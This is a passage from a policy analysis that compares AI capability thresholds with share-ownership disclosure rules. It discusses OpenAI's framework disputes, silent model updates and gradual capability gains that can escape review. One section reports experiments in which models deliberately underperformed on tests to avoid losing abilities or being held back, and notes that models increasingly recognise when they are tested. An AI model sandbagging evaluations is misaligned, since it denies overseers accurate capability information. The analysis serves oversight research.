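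The old framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls and let others continue. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

This was less than a plain reading of "halt" requires. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, so it could end the halt without changing the threshold. It does not appear to have published the new framework yet. When it does, readers can simply check whether Astra would still count as Critical under the new wording.

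### Changes after the tests

A developer can test a model and later change what customers get under the same name, without retraining the model. New tools, more computing power or a weaker safety filter could each make the product more dangerous than the tested version.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such changes from what companies disclose. It scored nine companies that offer access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions, such as whether each company gives its models stable version names and publishes changes in their behaviour. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and the other audited the evidence. The companies averaged 44% of the maximum score.

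Seven of the nine published safety results with figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. For example, customers can request dated versions of GPT-5, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's report calls the model it tested "gpt-5-thinking" and doesn't say which dated version that was.

Anthropic came closest, because it said it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is good elicitation, but it makes the result harder to connect to the released version.

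The study measured disclosure, so it can't show how often companies make changes that affect safety, or whether any company has made them to avoid a review. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months, but it listed them in public release notes. Better records are possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from the version's contents, so a tester who notes the code can later check that the model is the same.

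Developers can also update their safety reports. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) lists later additions by date, including one about always-on agents that use the model. Investors must similarly amend a Schedule 13D when the facts in it change materially.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. The group said the release broke both OpenAI's own promise and SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

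*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and its experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

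The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. It mentions cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy only where it describes the risk, and the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI's defence therefore depends heavily on whether the requirement applied.

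The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The model failed every CyScenarioBench challenge, which supports OpenAI's position, but government testers observed tens of hours of productive work, which counts against it. OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but it treated the model as lacking it, and so avoided a requirement that its internal monitoring was not ready to meet. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53's duty to follow a framework will be weak if the state lets a company resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release.

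A similar argument followed the Hugging Face break-in. Several experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. A model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and in August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

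### When a duty depends on the developer's own finding

If a duty begins when a developer finds that its model has crossed a threshold, the developer can avoid the duty without lying, by not making the finding. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can respond to a worrying test result by asking for more research, which may be sensible but also postpones the finding. However, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before a formal finding if a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

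Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, identify this weakness in their own proposal. A government would have to notify a committee of legislators within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. As first described, this duty depends on the government's own finding about the commander's responsibility for what the weapon does, so a government could avoid the duty by declining to make the finding. They therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself, which a government must give before using the weapon.

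An AI rule could attach a duty to something a developer has to do anyway, such as starting a large training run or giving staff access to a new model. The 5% ownership threshold already works this way, because an investor crosses it by buying shares. The rule for choosing between Schedule 13D and Schedule 13G is weaker because it depends on the investor's purpose, and it was hard to tell when HG Vora's purpose changed.

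### Why do companies declare that a model has reached a threshold?

Developers don't always avoid unwelcome findings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than Anthropic had used for any earlier model. Anthropic described this as a precaution.

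The High rating probably did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse, so it could announce the rating and release the model on the same day. The rating also showed customers that the model was very capable, and Fortune (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it himself. Denying the capability would have been risky, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, and American and British government testers had early access to the model.

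Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical. Genuine concern probably explains much of this caution. The Hugging Face break-in may also have influenced OpenAI, because a denial would have been hard to believe so soon afterwards.

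These declarations don't show how often developers decide that a model falls below a threshold, because a company that does so quietly attracts little attention. The SEC's study of swaps had a similar problem, since it mainly examined investors who had filed.

Declaring Astra Critical also did not delay its release for long. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out Critical. A developer has less reason to resist a finding when it can still decide for itself whether to release the model. If crossing the threshold had meant waiting for a regulator's permission, as exporters of restricted chips must, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to treat an uncertain result as below the threshold.

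## Could an AI system pass a capability threshold unnoticed through its own conduct or gradual improvement?

A model can cross a capability threshold unnoticed even if its developer tests it honestly. It may score below its real ability, or it may improve in steps that are each too small to prompt a review. Researchers have found models underperforming on purpose, though mostly in artificial experiments. Gradual improvement is the more pressing problem, because it is already happening inside AI companies and doesn't require anyone to hide anything.

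### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging can come from the model itself as well as from a developer that chooses weak tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the safety lab Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems and a document about the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 99% when the document rewarded a high score, but 34% when it warned that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove the ability. In a 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to chemistry questions after reading that a high score would prevent its release.

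These settings were artificial. The researchers wrote the warning, made sure the model would read it, and often gave the model a goal that a low score would protect, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed without such a goal. The experiments show that a model can respond to such a warning, but not how often models underperform in real safety tests, which don't normally include one. A model could still infer what depends on its score, because companies publish their capability thresholds and models learn from public text.

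A model can underperform only on tests if it can recognise when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to check directly for underperformance by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also exposed many cases of cheating. METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved. The method also works only if a model writes down the relevant reasoning.

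Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger, and that the models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 1,000 models, 300 of which are above a capability threshold, and a tenth of those 300 underperform enough to score below it. If the test is otherwise accurate, the regulator clears 730 models, of which 30 (about 4%) are above the threshold. More questions or repeated runs would reduce random error, but they wouldn't catch those 30 models. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a model is above the threshold than a low score is that it is below.

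A test can also be too easy. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was probably in line with earlier progress and unlikely to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that models' abilities in AI research were getting harder to measure.

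### How small changes add up

An AI system's capabilities depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on the tools, memory and instructions around them. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that can turn its own experience into training data, retrain its weights, and edit its tools, memory and instructions. These edits take effect at once, with no training.

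The system can also combine these changes by adding a tool, using it to create training data, training the model's weights on that data and then removing the tool. The model keeps the ability, while the surrounding software returns to roughly its original size. A reviewer who compared only the tools before and after would see no difference.

Suppose a rule requires a review whenever a single change raises a system's output by at least 25%. Over six months, the developer gains 15% from further training, 15% from new tools and 10% from a better memory. None of these changes requires a review, but together they raise output by about 45%, because 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.45. If the developer also increases the number of copies by 20% on four occasions, output triples. (These figures are invented, and the effect of the copies is generous, because copies may repeat one another's work.)

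Once developers have trained a model, they can easily run more copies of it. *The Closing Window* notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one may take only a few. A test of one copy can't show what thousands of copies could do together.

The evidence for self-improvement is strongest where computers can check the results. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% worked towards a target that a machine could check for free, such as a software test or an exact answer. Improvement on such targets may not carry over to law or medicine, where experts have to judge the work. This is less reassuring for cybersecurity, because a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded.

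### How much can a regular test miss?

If a system's ability doubles every *d* months and the developer tests it every *T* months, the largest gain between two tests is:

missed gain = 2^(T ÷ d)

With a doubling every three months and a test every six, a model can improve fourfold between tests (2^(6 ÷ 3)). A model just below the threshold at one test could therefore be at almost four times the threshold by the next. If it crosses the threshold halfway between tests, it has three months to double before the next test.

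A doubling time of three months is realistic for at least one ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on one chip, using up to 40 hours of computing per attempt. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

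The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The table applies the formula to both rates.

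| Time between tests | Missed gain, doubling every 3 months | Missed gain, doubling every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 1.8 times |

Testing every six months may therefore be adequate for one measure and far too slow for another, even when both come from the same experiments. Efficiency probably matters more for a company that runs thousands of experiments, since doubling efficiency has the same effect as making every chip twice as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate is also uncertain. Their 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which would make the six-month gain between 2.3 and 11.5 times.

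Even if every new version is tested, a rule that compares each version only with the last can miss a large gain made in small steps. Suppose the rule requires a review when a version is at least 50% better than its predecessor. If a developer's models double in ability every three months and it updates them monthly, each version is 26% better than the last. The rule would never require a review, even though the models would be 16 times as capable after a year. The developer could also reduce each step to 12% by updating twice as often. Comparing each version with the last reviewed version would trigger a review after two months, when the gain reached 59%.

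An AI system may improve without a new version. Jaffe and Sherburn had an existing model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, and its efficiency rose by about 1.4 times. Chance could explain that result, but if the gain is real, it equals about six weeks of progress on their trend, with no change to the weights.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If models help to build better models, doubling times could shorten, and tests at fixed intervals would miss more. The evidence from AI companies is mixed, partly because they measured different things.

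Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and investment.

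In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors. The claim is in some tension with the October finding but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because Kavukcuoglu was explaining the source of the gains and the index measured their speed. AI could do a growing share of the work while progress continued at the same pace, if each improvement took more work than the last.

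METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other plausible analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

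METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might look slower than it was, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't fully check these judgements, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence removed at Anthropic's request. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers speed up.

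Figures for individual workers are much higher. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Research may have sped up less than these figures suggest. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the researcher's speed. Kwa, a METR researcher, also doubts that research has sped up as much as code output, although some colleagues disagree with his analysis.

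Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a large speed-up for researchers could produce only a doubling in overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

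0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where researchers' labour and experimental computing matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range for the start of the acceleration is roughly four to nine times, and her estimate for today is about ten because researchers have already found the easier improvements. A threshold set at a doubling of researchers' productivity would therefore come much earlier than one set at a doubling of overall progress.

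AI still seems weaker at choosing what to work on. *TasteVal* gave models a fixed problem and a clear score, so it didn't test this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

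AI is probably speeding up well-specified research at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether this holds for more open-ended work or at every company. A useful test would score several companies' internal models on the same index and date each model by when staff first used it.

### Had Anthropic already crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, a model crosses it when Anthropic's capabilities progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The baseline is fixed, so Anthropic can't avoid the threshold by comparing each model only with the previous one. But a change in pace is hard to see until several models have established a new trend.

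Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, in the private version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

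METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That week, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

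There may be no exact date on which Anthropic crossed its threshold. Plausible estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so in August the company could reasonably say that it had not shown a doubling, while METR could reasonably say that one might already have happened. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic's models underperformed or that the company hid them from METR. But almost four months passed between 15 July and METR's published review. If a model's ability doubled every three months, it would have increased about 2.4 times by then.

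### Models that never reach the public

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company covered the model in its risk report, but a review that began only at release would not have examined it.

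Suppose a developer builds a new model every three months, uses each one to help build the next, and releases only every fourth model. A review at release would examine the fourth model after the first three had already contributed to its development. *The Closing Window* argues that a model that can speed up the development of catastrophically dangerous systems deserves restraint even if it can't cause a catastrophe itself. On that view, review would need to begin before staff use the model for research. Anthropic's risk report describes a process for reviewing models before internal deployment, though the company conducts those reviews itself.

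Public releases also give an incomplete picture of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. METR could include these models because Anthropic told it when most employees first had access to them, but METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

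Outside testing before a release may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold either. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its launch in September and examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the companies planned to release them.

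### How does this compare with creeping share purchases?

An investor who buys 0.1% of a company every week passes 5% after about a year. No single purchase would attract much attention, but Section 13(d) counts the investor's whole holding, so buying slowly doesn't avoid the filing. Disclosure can still go out of date between reports, as it did while HG Vora was buying Ryder shares. An AI model's test results go out of date in a similar way when the model improves between six-monthly tests.

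Improvements to an AI system are harder to add up than shares, because a new tool, a larger memory and a round of training cannot be measured in a common unit. Their effects may also overlap or strengthen one another, so a developer can learn the combined effect only by testing the whole system again.

Someone also has to decide to buy each block of shares. An AI system can cross a threshold through ordinary work, when one engineer adds a tool, another improves the memory and a third runs more copies, without any of them thinking about the rule. An anti-evasion clause like the one in *CSX* would not apply, because there would be no plan or scheme to evade the rule. Even Francis Rondeau, who said he had not known about the 5% rule, could have worked out his stake by counting his shares. A developer who knows the rule may still need to run new tests to find out whether its system has crossed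 the threshold.

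## What should a trigger count, and over what period?

Regulators can close many of these gaps by changing what a trigger counts, whose amounts it adds up and when the count resets. Each change also captures some harmless investors or models. In the best-documented example, Britain and later the EU decided to count economic exposure to a company's shares as well as votes.

### How Britain and the EU came to count derivatives

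British investors mostly used contracts for difference (CfDs), which work much like cash-settled swaps. *Disclosure of Contracts for Difference* (2007), a consultation paper from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, estimated that CfDs drove about 30% of UK share trades in some way. Banks generally didn't vote the shares they held as hedges according to their clients' wishes. But clients sometimes asked them to, and some investors had used CfDs to build stakes in secret. The regulator concluded that the problem was real but occasional.

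The regulator proposed two remedies. One would have exempted CfD holders whose contracts barred them from seeking votes or arranging to buy the hedge shares, and who declared that they didn't want the votes. The other would have made everyone with CfDs on more than 5% of a company disclose them, at an initial cost of £20–50 million. The regulator thought the choice was finely balanced. According to the European Commission (2011), it decided after the consultation that the exemption would be hard to enforce.

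In April 2005, a company controlled by the Agnelli family took out a cash-settled swap on about 7% of the carmaker Fiat's shares (European Commission, 2010). In August the two sides changed the contract so that the company could receive the shares instead of cash. When a group of banks converted a loan into new shares, which would have cut the family's stake from 30% to 23%, the family used the shares from the swap to stay at 30%. An investor could similarly meet every condition of an exemption until just before it wanted the votes.

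The British regulator also dropped the separate 5% threshold for CfDs. Investors already had to disclose 3% in shares, so separate thresholds would have let them hold almost 8% in secret, according to the trade press report *FSA to order CFD disclosure*. The final rule applied a single 3% threshold to shares and similar instruments combined. It took effect on 1 June 2009, three months early (WiredGov, *New Contracts for Difference disclosure regime to take effect in June*, 2009). An investor with 4.9% in shares and 9% in swaps would have had to report long before reaching that position.

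Some derivatives gain less than the underlying share when its price rises. Britain therefore adjusted for a derivative's "delta", the change in its price as a fraction of the change in the share's price. An option that gains 40p when the share gains £1 has a delta of 0.4, so such an option on a million shares counted as 400,000 shares. This is more accurate than counting all million, but the figure changes as the share price moves.

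France tried a weaker rule from November 2009. Investors had to report cash-settled derivatives only after crossing a threshold in shares and options, so the investor with 4.9% in shares could still have kept its swaps secret. In October 2010, the luxury-goods group LVMH surprised its competitor Hermès by revealing a stake of about 17%, built largely with cash-settled swaps.

The EU's Transparency Directive, which sets minimum disclosure rules for member states, originally did not cover cash-settled derivatives. Seven countries also counted shares separately from instruments that gave a right to buy shares, so an investor could have 4.5% of each and report neither. The EU amended the directive in 2013, and Britain applied the remaining changes in November 2015, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Transparency Directive Implementation* (2015), an official review of the British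 plans. RegAlert's *Regulatory Technical Standards on major shareholdings* (2014) summarises the detailed standards, which require investors to add shares and derivatives together and set out how to calculate delta.

### Did counting derivatives work?

The British regulator told the European Commission that it had seen no dramatic increase in announcements, had heard no complaints that trading had become harder, and did not believe that takeovers had suffered. This is mildly reassuring, but the regulator was judging its own rule after less than two years. Switzerland, which began counting cash-settled derivatives in 2007, found that investors seldom disclosed them without also disclosing shares. Neither country's experience shows how many secret stakes the rule prevented. Researchers could test this by checking whether the kinds of campaign in which activists had once used large derivative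 positions became public earlier after the change.

There is better evidence that disclosure rules affect takeovers. *Disclosure Regulation and Corporate Acquisitions* (Ormazabal, Bonetti and Duro, 2019) examines the original Transparency Directive, which countries adopted at different times between 2007 and 2009. Takeovers of listed companies fell sharply within a year of adoption, mainly in countries with strict enforcement and few takeover defences. Bidders also held smaller stakes before making their bids. The staggered dates make it unlikely that the financial crisis explains the whole drop. But the directive also changed what companies themselves had to publish, and it did not yet count cash-settled derivatives. The study supports the general warning that earlier disclosure can deter bidders, but it does not show how much the later change to count those derivatives added.

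The European Commission estimated that each heavy user of derivatives would spend €100,000–600,000 to start counting them. Most of that was for software, since banks and funds already record their derivatives. The Commission limited pointless reports by exempting market makers, which constantly buy and sell on clients' behalf, and some bank holdings.

### Counting more of what makes a model capable

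The equivalent change in an AI rule is to count every kind of work that makes a model more capable. The EU already includes fine-tuning and synthetic data in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the total for the compute a developer saves, multiplying it by up to ten when a model learns from an existing one. Such a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as up to 2 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

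However, nobody knows the right adjustment for a particular model. If distillation had cut this developer's compute by a factor of only 2.5, as in one set of experiments, the model would count as 5 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. A regulator would be relying on an estimate that the developer can dispute instead of a total that a cloud company can record.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's avoids the estimate but covers many weak models. A spelling checker trained with 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP teacher would be counted at more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A better rule would use the connection to a powerful teacher as a reason for a short test, and base any heavier duties on the result.

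Inference is harder to include because the total depends on how people use the model after release. A rule could instead count the most computing a developer lets the model use on one task, and require tests at that setting. This would cover a developer that releases a modest model with a very large thinking budget. Ansari finds that the technology behind most ways of monitoring or restricting inference is already in commercial use, but he considers none of these methods adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. People who run a downloaded model could also ignore the developer's limit.

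### Adding up work by several companies

Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company adds 2 × 10^25 and passes the result to a third, which adds another 2 × 10^25. Training the final model took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no company used more than 9 × 10^25. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would miss the model if it counted each company's training separately.

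The rule could require each company to add its own compute to the total already used to train the model it started from. Officials would not have to prove that the companies were acting together, which was the difficulty with wolf packs. But they would need to know which model each company had started from, and Cursor left that out of its launch announcement for Composer 2.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It would have treated smaller modifications as versions of the original, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. This would have spared most people who adapt a model, but it would also have given them a new threshold to stay below.

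Any allowance for small modifications should apply to their combined total. Seven rounds of fine-tuning at 14% each would nearly double the compute used, but a rule that applied Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% allowance to each round separately would exempt all seven.

### When should the count start again?

Merger law has a precedent for adding up changes over time. The EU's Merger Regulation treats several deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal, so a buyer can't avoid review by acquiring a business in pieces. But the rule doesn't combine the deals when a company buys ten small competitors from ten different owners.

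For AI models, the trigger should count all capability gains since the last full review. If the count restarted sooner, a developer could avoid review indefinitely by making small gains each month. A new model name, a brief test or a new financial year should not restart the count, because none of these lets anyone examine the accumulated change.

A baseline that never moves, even after a review, suits lasting safeguards better than it suits repeated reviews. Once a developer's models are twice as capable as a fixed baseline, later models will usually exceed that level too. That is a good reason to keep security measures in place, but a rule that required a new review each time would require one for every minor update.

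Laws often require a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the duty to the type of change:

| Change | Duty |
|---|---|
| A large gain on set tests, a marked change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
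| New tools, instructions, safety filters or inference budgets | An entry in a disclosure log |

This would let a company fix a faulty safety filter without waiting for a review, and would leave a record that officials could use to spot many small changes adding up. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as examples. They acknowledge that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests while other behaviour changed, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret.

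### Can an anti-evasion clause cover the rest?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Since 2018, its governing law has explicitly covered any transaction whose structure is "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" review. The committee's earlier regulations gave an example of such a transaction, in which a foreign company sends money to an American citizen, who buys a business on its behalf.

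The clause gives CFIUS power to review the transaction, and officials then decide separately whether the transaction is dangerous. In *CSX*, by contrast, the finding that TCI had schemed to evade disclosure meant that it had broken disclosure law. A mistaken finding of evasion is less serious when it immediately leads only to a review, because a harmless deal can still go ahead. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it has used the clause or how many evasive deals it has missed.

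An AI regulator could similarly have the power to review any model that a developer had arranged to keep below a threshold. This would cover a company that put half of a training run in a subsidiary's name for no technical reason. It would be much less useful against distillation, because the developer could truthfully say it wanted to save money. It would not help with gradual improvement that nobody planned.

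Without a test of intent, a rule can catch investors who did not mean to avoid disclosure. The European Commission discussed a clause that would have barred investors from using derivatives when the "purpose or effect" was to avoid notification. An investor that chose swaps because they were cheaper could have broken this rule, and courts would have had to decide case by case which uses were acceptable. The Commission also noted that countries without specific rules on these derivatives had been unable to rely on general principles, as Germany found with Porsche and Schaeffler.

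Critics object that vague anti-evasion clauses sacrifice the certainty that justifies a fixed threshold. Judge Winter made this argument in *CSX*. It is strong against clauses that depend on motive, but much weaker against counting more kinds of holdings, such as swaps. The British regulator concluded that general disclosure would be easier to comply with than rules that depended on contract terms and the parties' intentions. An investor can easily add its swaps to its shares, but may struggle to predict how a judge will interpret its emails. Regulators should therefore broaden the count first and use an anti-evasion clause only for arrangements they failed to foresee.

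CFIUS also restores some certainty by letting parties who are unsure whether the rules cover their deal submit it voluntarily. Once the committee clears the deal, they are generally safe from a later challenge. An AI developer could ask for a similar ruling before an expensive training run.

### Several triggers, any one of which is enough

If a rule applies only when two conditions are both met, a company can avoid it by not meeting one of them. The 2022 chip limits had this weakness, since Nvidia only had to reduce its chips' link speed to avoid them. SB 1047 would have had it too. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a developer could have crossed the compute threshold without the bill applying.

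An earlier draft of SB 1047 would also have covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have included developers who reached the same performance with less compute. Transformer calls such a test "a bit of a fudge" but considers it worth having in a fast-moving industry. Developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, which is much harder than predicting how much compute the training will use.

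### How far below the danger point should the line be?

Take the earlier test, on which scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a level of 70. A review threshold of 70 would miss half of the models whose true level was exactly 70. To catch 95% of them, the threshold has to be lower:

threshold = 70 − (1.645 × 3) = about 65

The table shows the trade-off for a dangerous model with a true level of 72 and a harmless one with a true level of 62, if the errors are normally distributed.

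| Review threshold | Chance of catching the dangerous model | Chance of reviewing the harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75% | 0.4% |
| 68 | 91% | 2% |
| 66 | 98% | 9% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 66 catches many more of the dangerous models, with a modest increase in unnecessary reviews. Lowering it to 64 adds little safety and sends a quarter of these harmless models to review. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation to 1.5. The regulator could then catch 95% of models at level 70 with a threshold of about 67.5, so more testing can reduce unnecessary reviews.

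A lower threshold also makes gaming less harmful. With a threshold of 66, a developer that wants no more than a 5% chance of review must keep its model's true level at about 61, instead of 65 under the higher threshold. The margin doesn't help much against a model that deliberately scores 20 points below its ability, because the margin allows only for ordinary error.

By the end of 2009, five European countries had set their ownership disclosure thresholds at 3% and two at 2%, below the EU's 5%. According to the European Commission, regulators in countries that moved to 3% reported a wave of new filings but no market disruption or complaints from the industry. Investors mostly had to add another alert to their software. A capability test costs more than that, so we can infer little from this about the burden on a small AI company.

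### A developer caught by a combined rule

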